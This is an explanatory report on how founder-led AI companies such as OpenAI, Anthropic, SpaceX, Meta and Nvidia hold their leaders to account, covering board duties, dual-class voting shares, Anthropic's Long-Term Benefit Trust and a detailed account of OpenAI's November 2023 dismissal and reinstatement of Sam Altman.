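# How founder-led AI companies hold their leaders to account for personal and corporate conduct

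## What founder-led AI companies are and what it means to hold a leader to account

A founder-led company is one whose chief executive or controlling figure is one of its founders, whether or not that person holds most of the votes. Many of the best-known AI companies fit this description, and two of them have lost a founder and taken him back within days. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back in the job within a week. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 amid press reports about his private life. The board accepted his resignation a day before the company announced it (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member*, 2026), and he returned 11 days after the announcement. Neither man held enough votes to keep himself in place, though some other AI founders do.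 This report examines who can hold such leaders to account and whether attempts to do so change anything.

### Boards, officers and their duties

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive is an officer, one of the senior managers who run the business day to day. Most directors have other jobs. They meet a few times a year and learn much of what they know about the company from the officers they are supposed to oversee.

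One person can be both an officer and a director, and founders usually are. When Huang left, Nvidia announced that he had given up his posts as president and chief executive and his seat on the board. The same announcement named Harvey Jones, a former head of the software company Synopsys, as the board's first chair.

Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own. American courts enforce both, but judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, on decent information and with no personal stake, so even a foolish decision is usually lawful. These duties therefore restrain a leader's self-dealing more than they restrain risk-taking.

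OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This gives a board more grounds for judging its chief executive. The public gets no vote, however, and under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike the balance.

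### The companies and who runs them

| Company | Founder in charge | Post | Formal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive | Depends on the board, whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Influence without control: a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI and X | Elon Musk | Chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman | Controls the votes |
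| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive and chairman | Controls the votes |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | President and chief executive | Depends on the board |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | Chief executive | Controls the board's votes, according to press reports from 2025 |

Musk's AI laboratory, xAI, merged with the social network X, and SpaceX, his rocket company, then bought the combined business, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX has since listed on the Nasdaq. Fortune (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the listing at roughly 82.4%. Under the share structure in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in May, he can choose the whole board, so the directors who would have to dismiss him keep their seats only as long as he wants them there.

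In October 2026 the boards of SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, formed special committees to explore a merger, as Dow reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (2026). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, still describes the merger as under evaluation and notes that it may never happen.

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before founding Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025, *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, published in The Information, described documents that the start-up had shared with potential investors. The terms would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. The deal had not closed yet, and the company declined to comment when Garfinkle (2025) asked about it for *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, so the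 evidence for this entry in the table is weaker than for the others.

The investors Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about what such a clause does. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures thought it defeats the purpose of having a board, because the other directors no longer have a real say in large decisions such as selling the company. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures thought it addresses a real problem, because investors gain board seats with every funding round until they can outnumber the founders and the independent directors. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said these terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has.

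Stevens's remark applies to more than start-ups. On paper, Altman and Huang are the easiest leaders in the table to remove, but both returned almost immediately after being removed. Huang had no special votes, but much of the technology industry lobbied for his return and a president took credit for it, as Nolan (2026) described in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The last column of the table shows who may lawfully remove a leader, but the legal documents are little help in predicting whether the removal would last.

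### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost anything they approve of in an institution. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a narrower definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever is entitled to the explanation, such as a board, a court or a committee of Congress. Bovens had the European Union's institutions in mind, but his definition isn't specific to them.

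Publicity alone does not hold a leader to account in this sense. A newspaper investigation can give a forum information, but nobody has to answer unless a forum takes it up. A chief executive who discusses a scandal with a friendly podcaster isn't giving an account either, because the chief executive chooses the questioner and whether to appear at all.

For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow. A board that questions its chief executive closely and then clears them has still held them to account, provided it could have decided otherwise. Founders' votes matter because they can leave a board without that choice. Musk's directors can ask him anything, but it is hard to see what they could do if his answers were unsatisfactory.

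Bovens counts informal consequences as part of accountability, including public embarrassment and a refusal to approve what the actor wants to do next. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman who exposes waste, for example, usually can't punish anyone and leaves that to parliament. Former employees of AI companies similarly can't fire anybody, but a regulator or a judge may read what they publish. Somebody must already have the power to punish, however. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning" in the definition of accountability.

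Control is a broader idea than accountability. An investor who attaches conditions to an investment controls what the company does next without asking anyone to justify what it has already done. Voting shares are also mainly a means of control, and they serve accountability only when their holders use them to judge past conduct.

Bovens points out that people who expect to face questions adjust their behaviour in advance. If a founder drops a questionable investment because the board would object, that decision does not appear in the public record. A study of scandals will therefore tend to understate what less public checks achieve.

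Information may come out, a decision may change, or a leader may lose power. Any of these results can occur without the others, so the cases in the following sections are easier to compare if they are kept separate. Altman lost power for less than a week. By the time Huang came back, Nvidia had set up a board committee on national security and export controls and was looking for its first chief compliance officer, and these are the lasting changes there so far. Someone who asks only whether the founder kept the job would count both episodes as failures and miss the changes at Nvidia.

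### Personal and corporate conduct

Personal conduct is what a leader does as an individual, including their honesty with colleagues, relationships, private investments and political donations. Corporate conduct is what the company does under that leader, including the products it releases and how it handles accidents and treats its staff. The two need different handling because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Dozens of people contribute to the release of an AI model, and an outsider can seldom work out who decided what. Courts and regulators often respond by holding the organisation as a whole responsible, which is practical, but a fine that the company pays may cost its founder very little. Another approach is to hold the person at the top responsible for what everyone did. This comes naturally when a founder is the public face of the company, but it can be unfair because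 the blame may bear little relation to what the founder did.

Personal conduct is usually easier to attribute to a leader than corporate conduct is, which may be part of why it forces leaders out faster.

The best reason for an AI company's overseers to care about a chief executive's private conduct is that it can show whether he or she is candid with them. Part-time directors rely on the chief executive for information about the company, including, at an AI developer, the results of safety tests that most of them couldn't check. If the chief executive has misled them about a personal matter, they have some reason to doubt what they've been told about the company. OpenAI's board cited a lack of candour when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Three years later, Nvidia announced that its directors were satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead".

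A second reason is financial. A leader with a private stake in a supplier or a potential merger partner has an interest that may conflict with the shareholders'. For example, Musk would be on both sides of a deal between Tesla and SpaceX, which is a reason to want someone else to negotiate the price, whatever one thinks of his character.

Leaders can also be exposed to pressure. Nolan reported that one of the women with whom Huang allegedly had affairs was suspected by US intelligence of being a Chinese asset. Huang disputes that she was one, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, as Orton reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). But a target of espionage can be a risk even if he has done nothing wrong, and foreign governments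 have an obvious motive to get close to whoever runs Nvidia because its chips are subject to American export controls.

Most private conduct, however, has no bearing on any of this. An affair between consenting adults who don't work together is little evidence of how either of them would handle a dangerous AI system. Customs also differ. Bovens lists the kinds of conduct for which officials must answer, and treats sexual propriety as a peculiarity of British and American politics. Many in the technology industry thought Huang should not have lost his job over the Nvidia affair. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote that "everyone in tech" thought the board had made a huge mistake. This is weak evidence about Huang, since founders have their own reasons to want founders to be hard to remove, but it shows how far a board's sense of what matters can differ from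 that of the people it deals with.

People can also use accusations to attack a leader. Musk co-founded OpenAI, now runs a competitor and has sued Altman. A rival's motive doesn't make an accusation false, but it does affect which accusations become public and when. If exposing an affair is enough to remove the head of an important company, anyone who wants that person gone, including a foreign intelligence service, has a reason to arrange an affair.

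These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A blackmailer has power over a chief executive who fears what the board would do if it learned of an affair. If the board tolerates affairs but insists on being told about any that create a risk, the chief executive can go to the directors first, and the threat loses most of its force. A board that dismisses people for the affair itself gives them a reason to hide it. It therefore seems sensible for boards to punish concealment from the board, undisclosed conflicts of interest and abuse of authority over staff, and to leave the rest of private life alone. This rule will be hard to apply when nobody can establish what the leader told the board.

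One could also object to this focus on character, since a well-designed company shouldn't depend so heavily on one person's virtues. Murati came close to saying so in June 2026, in what *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (The News International, 2026) called her first major interview in 18 months. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) summarises her argument, made while looking back on Altman's dismissal, as being that the AI industry has too few structural checks. The board vote that Murati reportedly negotiated at Thinking Machines would remove one of those checks. If Murati's argument is right, a founder's personal honesty matters most at companies like SpaceX and Meta, where the board cannot independently remove a dishonest founder.

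## Who holds the votes to remove a leader

Shareholders elect the directors, and only the directors can dismiss the chief executive, so a founder who controls the election of directors also controls the decision to dismiss. Many company charters let shareholders with a majority of the votes act in writing, without a meeting. Under such a charter, if the board dismisses a founder who holds most of the votes on Monday, he can replace the directors on Tuesday, and the new board can reappoint him on Wednesday. Directors know this in advance, so they have little reason to dismiss him.

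### How a small stake becomes a majority

Dual-class shares let a founder keep most of the votes after selling most of the company. Typically, each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. If the founder holds a fraction f of all the shares, the founder has 10f votes for every 1 − f votes held by the other shareholders, or 10f / (1 + 9f) of the total.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the company's shares, and those shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. The founder has a majority once 10f is greater than 1 − f, or when f is above 1/11, about 9.1%. A founder with 5% of the shares has 34% of the votes, and one with 20% has 71%. If the founder's shares carry k votes each, the threshold is 1/(k + 1), so a founder with a hundred votes per share needs less than 1% of the company.

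A founder needs even less than these figures to win an ordinary election, because many small shareholders never vote. If the holders of a fifth of the other shares don't vote, a founder with ten votes per share wins with about 7.4% of the equity.

A founder at the 9.1% threshold bears about $9 of every $100 that shareholders lose from a bad decision, yet nobody can outvote him. Economists call the gap between a controlling shareholder's votes and his financial stake the wedge, and most research on founder control studies the wedge's effects.

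Dual-class share structures have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 had more than one class.

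### Who could remove each leader tomorrow

| Company | Who could dismiss the leader | Who chooses those people | Who could change the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | A majority of the board | All shareholders, at one vote per share | The board and shareholders together |
| Meta | The board, on paper | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, including xAI | The board, on paper | Musk | Musk |
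| Thinking Machines Lab | No combination of the other directors, if press reports are right | Shareholders | Nobody without Murati's board votes, if press reports are right |
| OpenAI | A majority of the company's board | The OpenAI Foundation | Chiefly the foundation, within conditions set by two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic | A majority of the board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats, the co-founders for three | The board and the co-founders together; the trust also has its own amendment rules |

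Nvidia has a single class of voting shares. Huang held less than 4% of them in 2025, and the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each held more. He could neither outvote nor replace the directors who accepted his resignation in November 2026. If shareholders had thought the board was wrong, they could have elected different directors at the next annual meeting, but the board reversed its decision long before then.

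At Meta, Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each. He held about 13.5% of the shares and about 61% of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders. He could defeat a proposal to give every share one vote even if all other shareholders supported it, because they hold only 39% of the votes. Meta would have to increase its share count by almost half, issuing only one-vote shares, before he fell below 50%.

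Musk has even more control at SpaceX, where he holds roughly 82.4% of the votes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so it has no separate public shareholders to appeal to. A director who objected to how Musk ran the AI business could resign and explain why in public, or go to court, but neither would remove him. Companies also have ways to limit shareholder suits.

If the terms that The Information described in 2025 are in force, Murati would hold a majority of the votes on Thinking Machines' board. With four other directors casting one vote each, she would cast five of the nine votes. Adding directors would not remove her majority, because her votes would rise with their number. Delaware law allows a charter to give one director extra votes. It also requires the board to propose any change to the charter, so the other directors could not start the process of removing her extra votes without her.

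However, Murati's weighted board vote doesn't stop shareholders from voting her off the board, and she would then lose her extra votes. Whether they could do this in practice depends on who holds the company's voting shares.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Altman has no special shares to protect him. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and replace the for-profit company's directors, regardless of the size of its investment. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but only the foundation could choose directors.

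The company's directors could therefore dismiss Altman by majority vote, or the foundation's directors could replace the company's board with people willing to dismiss him. The second option would matter most if the company's directors had grown too close to him, but mostly the same people sit on both boards. At the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also became directors of the company, and Altman sat on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the foundation's safety and security committee and could attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

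The foundation and the company share almost all of their directors, so if the company's board decided to keep Altman after a scandal, the foundation's board would be unlikely to overrule it. The foundation's power does prevent investors from installing their own board, but it adds little supervision of Altman beyond what the company's directors already provide.

The foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so no outside voters can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the closest thing to an outside check on the foundation, because they attached conditions to the restructuring and can enforce them.

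### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes how two bodies divide the choice of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

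Anthropic's board has seven seats, of which the trust fills four and the general vote fills three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's seats to the founders' share of the vote, because the trust has no part in the general vote and the founders' share doesn't count in electing the trust's directors.

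Everyone else has very little say. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and Anthropic warns them in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. They and other suppliers have some leverage over Anthropic's financing through their contracts, though Zinner notes that this is not evidence that any of them has used that leverage to apply pressure.

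Dismissing Dario Amodei would take four votes if all seven directors voted, and the trust's four directors could provide them. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. Amodei and his co-founders hold a majority of the general vote, but they could not use it to block either step. On paper, he is therefore easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg.

The trust's appointees have not always held a majority in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held seats that the trust fills. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

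For those five months, the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three. The charter then let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would surely have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails even without a tie-breaking vote. The trust's directors would have won, three to two, only if Amodei had not voted at all. The trustees could have ended the problem at any time by filling the seat.

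Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, lists the seven founders who decide how the Class F share votes: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also describes as a co-founder, is not among them. If a majority of the seven can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Dario Amodei therefore needs at least three of the others to agree with him to decide how the share votes.

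The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the Founder LLC for 90 days. Each founder may also name successors in a confidential ranked list, so shareholders may not know in advance who would inherit a founder's say.

Ordinary dual-class shares would have given the founders less security. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Together the seven therefore own roughly 10%. If their shares carried ten votes each and all others one, the founders would have about 52% of the votes. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would reduce their combined share of the votes to about 17%. The Class F share keeps it at 50.1% however many shares they give away or the company sells. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say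 in the Class F votes.

Founders may also keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the prospectus exhibits show Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Reuters relayed a report that his own stake was only about 2% (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

Public shareholders wouldn't gain control of Anthropic if its founders left, because the trust would still choose most of the directors. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will also divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Replacing most of a staggered board usually takes two annual meetings.

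### Who can overrule the trust

Under Delaware law, the board must propose a change to the charter and shareholders must approve it. Directors elected by the trust can therefore block an amendment by refusing to propose it, and the founders can block it by voting against it. Outside shareholders could not abolish either group's powers if both objected.

The trust is also subject to a separate agreement, whose amendment rules are less reassuring. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists several ways to change it. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change, and the trustees and directors could do so until the trust gained its board majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also act without the trustees' consent. The article presents this flexibility as sensible for an untested structure.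 It may be, but a leader's overseers are less secure if his allies can rewrite their powers.

It is unclear who could assemble that supermajority. In October 2026, loops found no provision in the charter for overriding the trustees and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

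If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's control over Amodei's job depends partly on the staff he manages. Employees might side with the trustees in a dispute, especially one about safety. But their jobs and much of their wealth depend on the company, and OpenAI's staff rallied strongly behind their chief executive in 2023.

### How independent the two overseers are

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as independent and its trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. OpenAI says its foundation is in control. Both companies have a reason to describe these bodies this way, and both bodies should face the same questions about who chose their members, what those members can do, and what happens to them if they displease the founder.

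The trust is more separate from management than the OpenAI Foundation is. Its trustees are a different group of people from Anthropic's directors, so they can review a board's decision to keep the chief executive without having made it themselves. Almost nobody at the foundation could do that at the time of the restructuring. The trust also does not profit when Anthropic does, because its share carries no economic rights. The foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so the money it has for charitable work rises and falls with the company's value. This gives a foundation director who wants to fund medical research, for example, a legitimate reason to avoid disrupting the business.

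The trust looks weaker on appointments. Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees have chosen their successors. They serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board. The Reuters article reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. She therefore learns in advance who will join the body that can have her brother dismissed. This gives management a chance to object before an appointment is final, though not a veto.

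Outsiders also had little information about the trust before Anthropic went public. In a Wall Street Journal article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Theo Francis called the trust opaque and reported that it could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Loops noted that a separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might commit the trust to electing particular people, though nothing shows that it does. But a company that asks the public to trust its overseers should let the public read the terms they work under, and Anthropic was very late in doing so.

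Another doubt is whether the trustees have the right expertise. Anthropic lists AI safety first among their areas of expertise. Four of the five seats were filled at the time of the filing, by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Their established reputations should make them harder to pressure. But none of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its members might handle a chief executive's undisclosed conflict of interest well but struggle to tell whether he had misled them about a dangerous model.

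Popular AI points out that, under the prospectus, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences the company by choosing directors and giving advice. The charter that loops read also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

OpenAI's nonprofit board once dismissed its chief executive, though the dismissal did not last. Anthropic's trustees are not known to have removed a director or opposed the founders on anything important. This might mean that the founders have behaved well, or that problems get settled in private. The trust has considerable legal power over Amodei, but outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees would use it.

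### What studies of founder control have found

Most of the research measures returns to shareholders, which are better evidence of whether founders make money than of whether anyone can correct them. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied large public American companies, 11% of which had a founder as chief executive. A portfolio with equal amounts invested in each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten its benchmark by 8.3% a year. After he controlled for differences between the companies and their chief executives, the advantage was 4.4% a year.

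Special voting shares are a separate matter, since a founder can run a company without them, as Huang does. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's study of technology companies listed since 1980. Over their first three years on the market, companies with more than one class of shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. The difference can't all be credited to the voting structure, because investors accept weak voting rights most readily when they badly want the shares. Founders who get special votes therefore tend to be those whose companies already look promising.

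*Extreme Governance* (Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, 2010) compares the market values of American dual-class companies from the 1990s and early 2000s to try to separate the effect of insiders' financial stakes from that of their votes. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. The estimates stayed about the same size but became less certain when the paper used a statistical method meant to account for companies choosing their own share structures. If the pattern holds, Zuckerberg's financial stake is good for Meta's other shareholders and his extra votes are bad for them.

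The effect of dual-class shares on a company's value also seems to depend on how long the company has been public. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares American companies that went public with dual-class shares to similar companies with one class. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations, but the advantage disappeared within roughly a decade. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, found something similar in 2018 among 157 dual-class companies. Seven or more years after going public, companies whose founders had special votes with no expiry date traded at a substantial discount to those whose special votes were set to expire. Few companies in his sample had been public for that long, so the size of the discount is uncertain.

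None of these samples includes a company like Anthropic, where power is split between founders' votes and a trust. But the results are consistent with a simple explanation, that a founder's judgement is most valuable early on and being unable to remove him does more harm later.

### Protecting the mission or the founder

The main defence of founder control at an AI company is that safety can be expensive. A developer might need to delay a profitable model because of bad test results. Shareholders who want this quarter's revenue could threaten to replace the directors, who could then pressure the chief executive to release it. If the founders hold the votes, shareholders can't carry out that threat, and the founders can delay the release. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it described its co-founders in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

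But a founder's votes protect whatever he decides. Zuckerberg's majority would shield a decision to rush out an unsafe product as well as a decision to delay it. The defence therefore depends on the founder caring more about the mission than the shareholders do, and on his still caring for as long as he holds the votes. If he changes his mind, or was never sincere, the same shares stop anyone from correcting him. Public benefit corporation status doesn't solve this, since it gives directors wide freedom in how they balance profit against purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described Anthropic's prospectus as leaving the company "wiggle room" on that promise.

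At Anthropic, the trust already elects most of the board, so short-term investors could not take over even if the founders had ordinary shares. Protecting the company from those investors is a good argument for the trust, but it doesn't explain why the founders also need 50.1% of the general vote.

The best reason for the extra votes is probably that outside shareholders might otherwise combine to abolish the trust by amendment. A majority of the general vote lets the founders help defend it. But if Mowshowitz is right about what the founders and employees can do together, that majority also makes the founders the people best placed to weaken the trust. A more protective arrangement would let the founders block changes to the trust but not help pass them over the trustees' objections.

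In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) proposed a more general remedy, in which a founder's special votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend them. They reasoned that a founder's edge fades as the business changes, and that he can sell much of his stake while keeping control, so his incentives may worsen as his judgement does. A ten-year limit would give an AI founder time to put safety ahead of early profits, but would eventually make him persuade those shareholders that he should stay. Anthropic tied its founders' share to their membership of a company instead of to a date, so the share could last for decades as long as three of the seven remain members.

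## Dismissal by the board: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors had the legal power to do so, and nobody challenged the decision in court. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board. This is the clearest case of how limited a board's power to dismiss a founder can be, even when the founder can't outvote the board.

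### Four votes out of six

At the time, a nonprofit called OpenAI, Inc. controlled the organisation, and its board had six members. The three who worked at the company were Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. None of the outsiders held equity in OpenAI.

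The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so removal required four votes. Altman and Brockman would have voted no, so the three outside directors needed Sutskever, and any one of those four could have blocked the dismissal.

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left the board in 2023, and the remaining directors couldn't agree on replacements. They had been feuding for more than a year, according to a New York Times report that Willison (2023) summarised. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A few new appointments could have reversed that majority, which gave the four directors who removed Altman a reason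 to hurry. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces much of the testimony.

Two earlier ways of removing Altman had failed. Before Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic, he and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, according to the Times report. Altman had also privately agreed, when he became chief executive, to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary, according to an April 2026 New Yorker profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Brockman described the promise as informal and altruistic, and Altman disputed that he had made it in exchange for the job. The promise was useless by 2023 because, of the two men, only Sutskever wanted Altman gone.

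### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors decided without telling Altman or Brockman. They told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, on Thursday night. Altman, who was in Las Vegas, learned on a video call at about noon Pacific time on Friday. Within half an hour, Brockman heard that he was no longer board chair but could keep his job. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, got about a minute's notice.

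The board gave its reason for dismissing Altman in one sentence of its public statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023). After a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities. They gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive and said they expected a seamless transition. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day.

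On Saturday, Altman worked from his San Francisco house, where he had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told the New Yorker he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day. He has said he was ready to accept the dismissal until others talked him into fighting it, though Mowshowitz thinks the New Yorker profile contradicts this. Investors pressed for his return. OpenAI's management told staff in a memo that malfeasance was not the reason for the dismissal, so employees knew even less about what Altman had supposedly done.

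On a tense call, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call said he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't remember this. In a separate meeting, executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without him and that this would betray its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever added that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his own answer was "definitely" no.

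That weekend the board also talked with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said that Toner seemed the most supportive of the directors and that practical obstacles ended the idea almost at once. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. *The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that Toner has said Sutskever's account is untrue.

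On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. By then, Murati was trying to bring both men back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, after other candidates reportedly turned the job down. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company.

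The staff letter came out on Monday. The signatories said they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, appointed new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* (2023) reported nearly 500 signatures, and Silicon Republic soon reported about 700 out of 770 staff. The final count was 745, or almost 97%. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

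The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation. He confirmed the arrangement to staff in OpenAI's announcement of his return and wrote that the company hadn't lost a single employee or customer. Microsoft, which had never had a board seat, would send a non-voting observer.

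### What the directors had against him

Early press accounts treated the dismissal as a fight over strategy. Fortune (2023), for example, relayed anonymous claims that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. The documents that have come out since are mostly about whether Altman told people the truth.

Sutskever wrote the main memo, which was 52 pages long, for the outside directors after one or more of them, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He wrote a separate memo about Brockman, and the two probably make up the roughly seventy pages that Farrow and Marantz described. On the first page of the main memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo in a disappearing email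 because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

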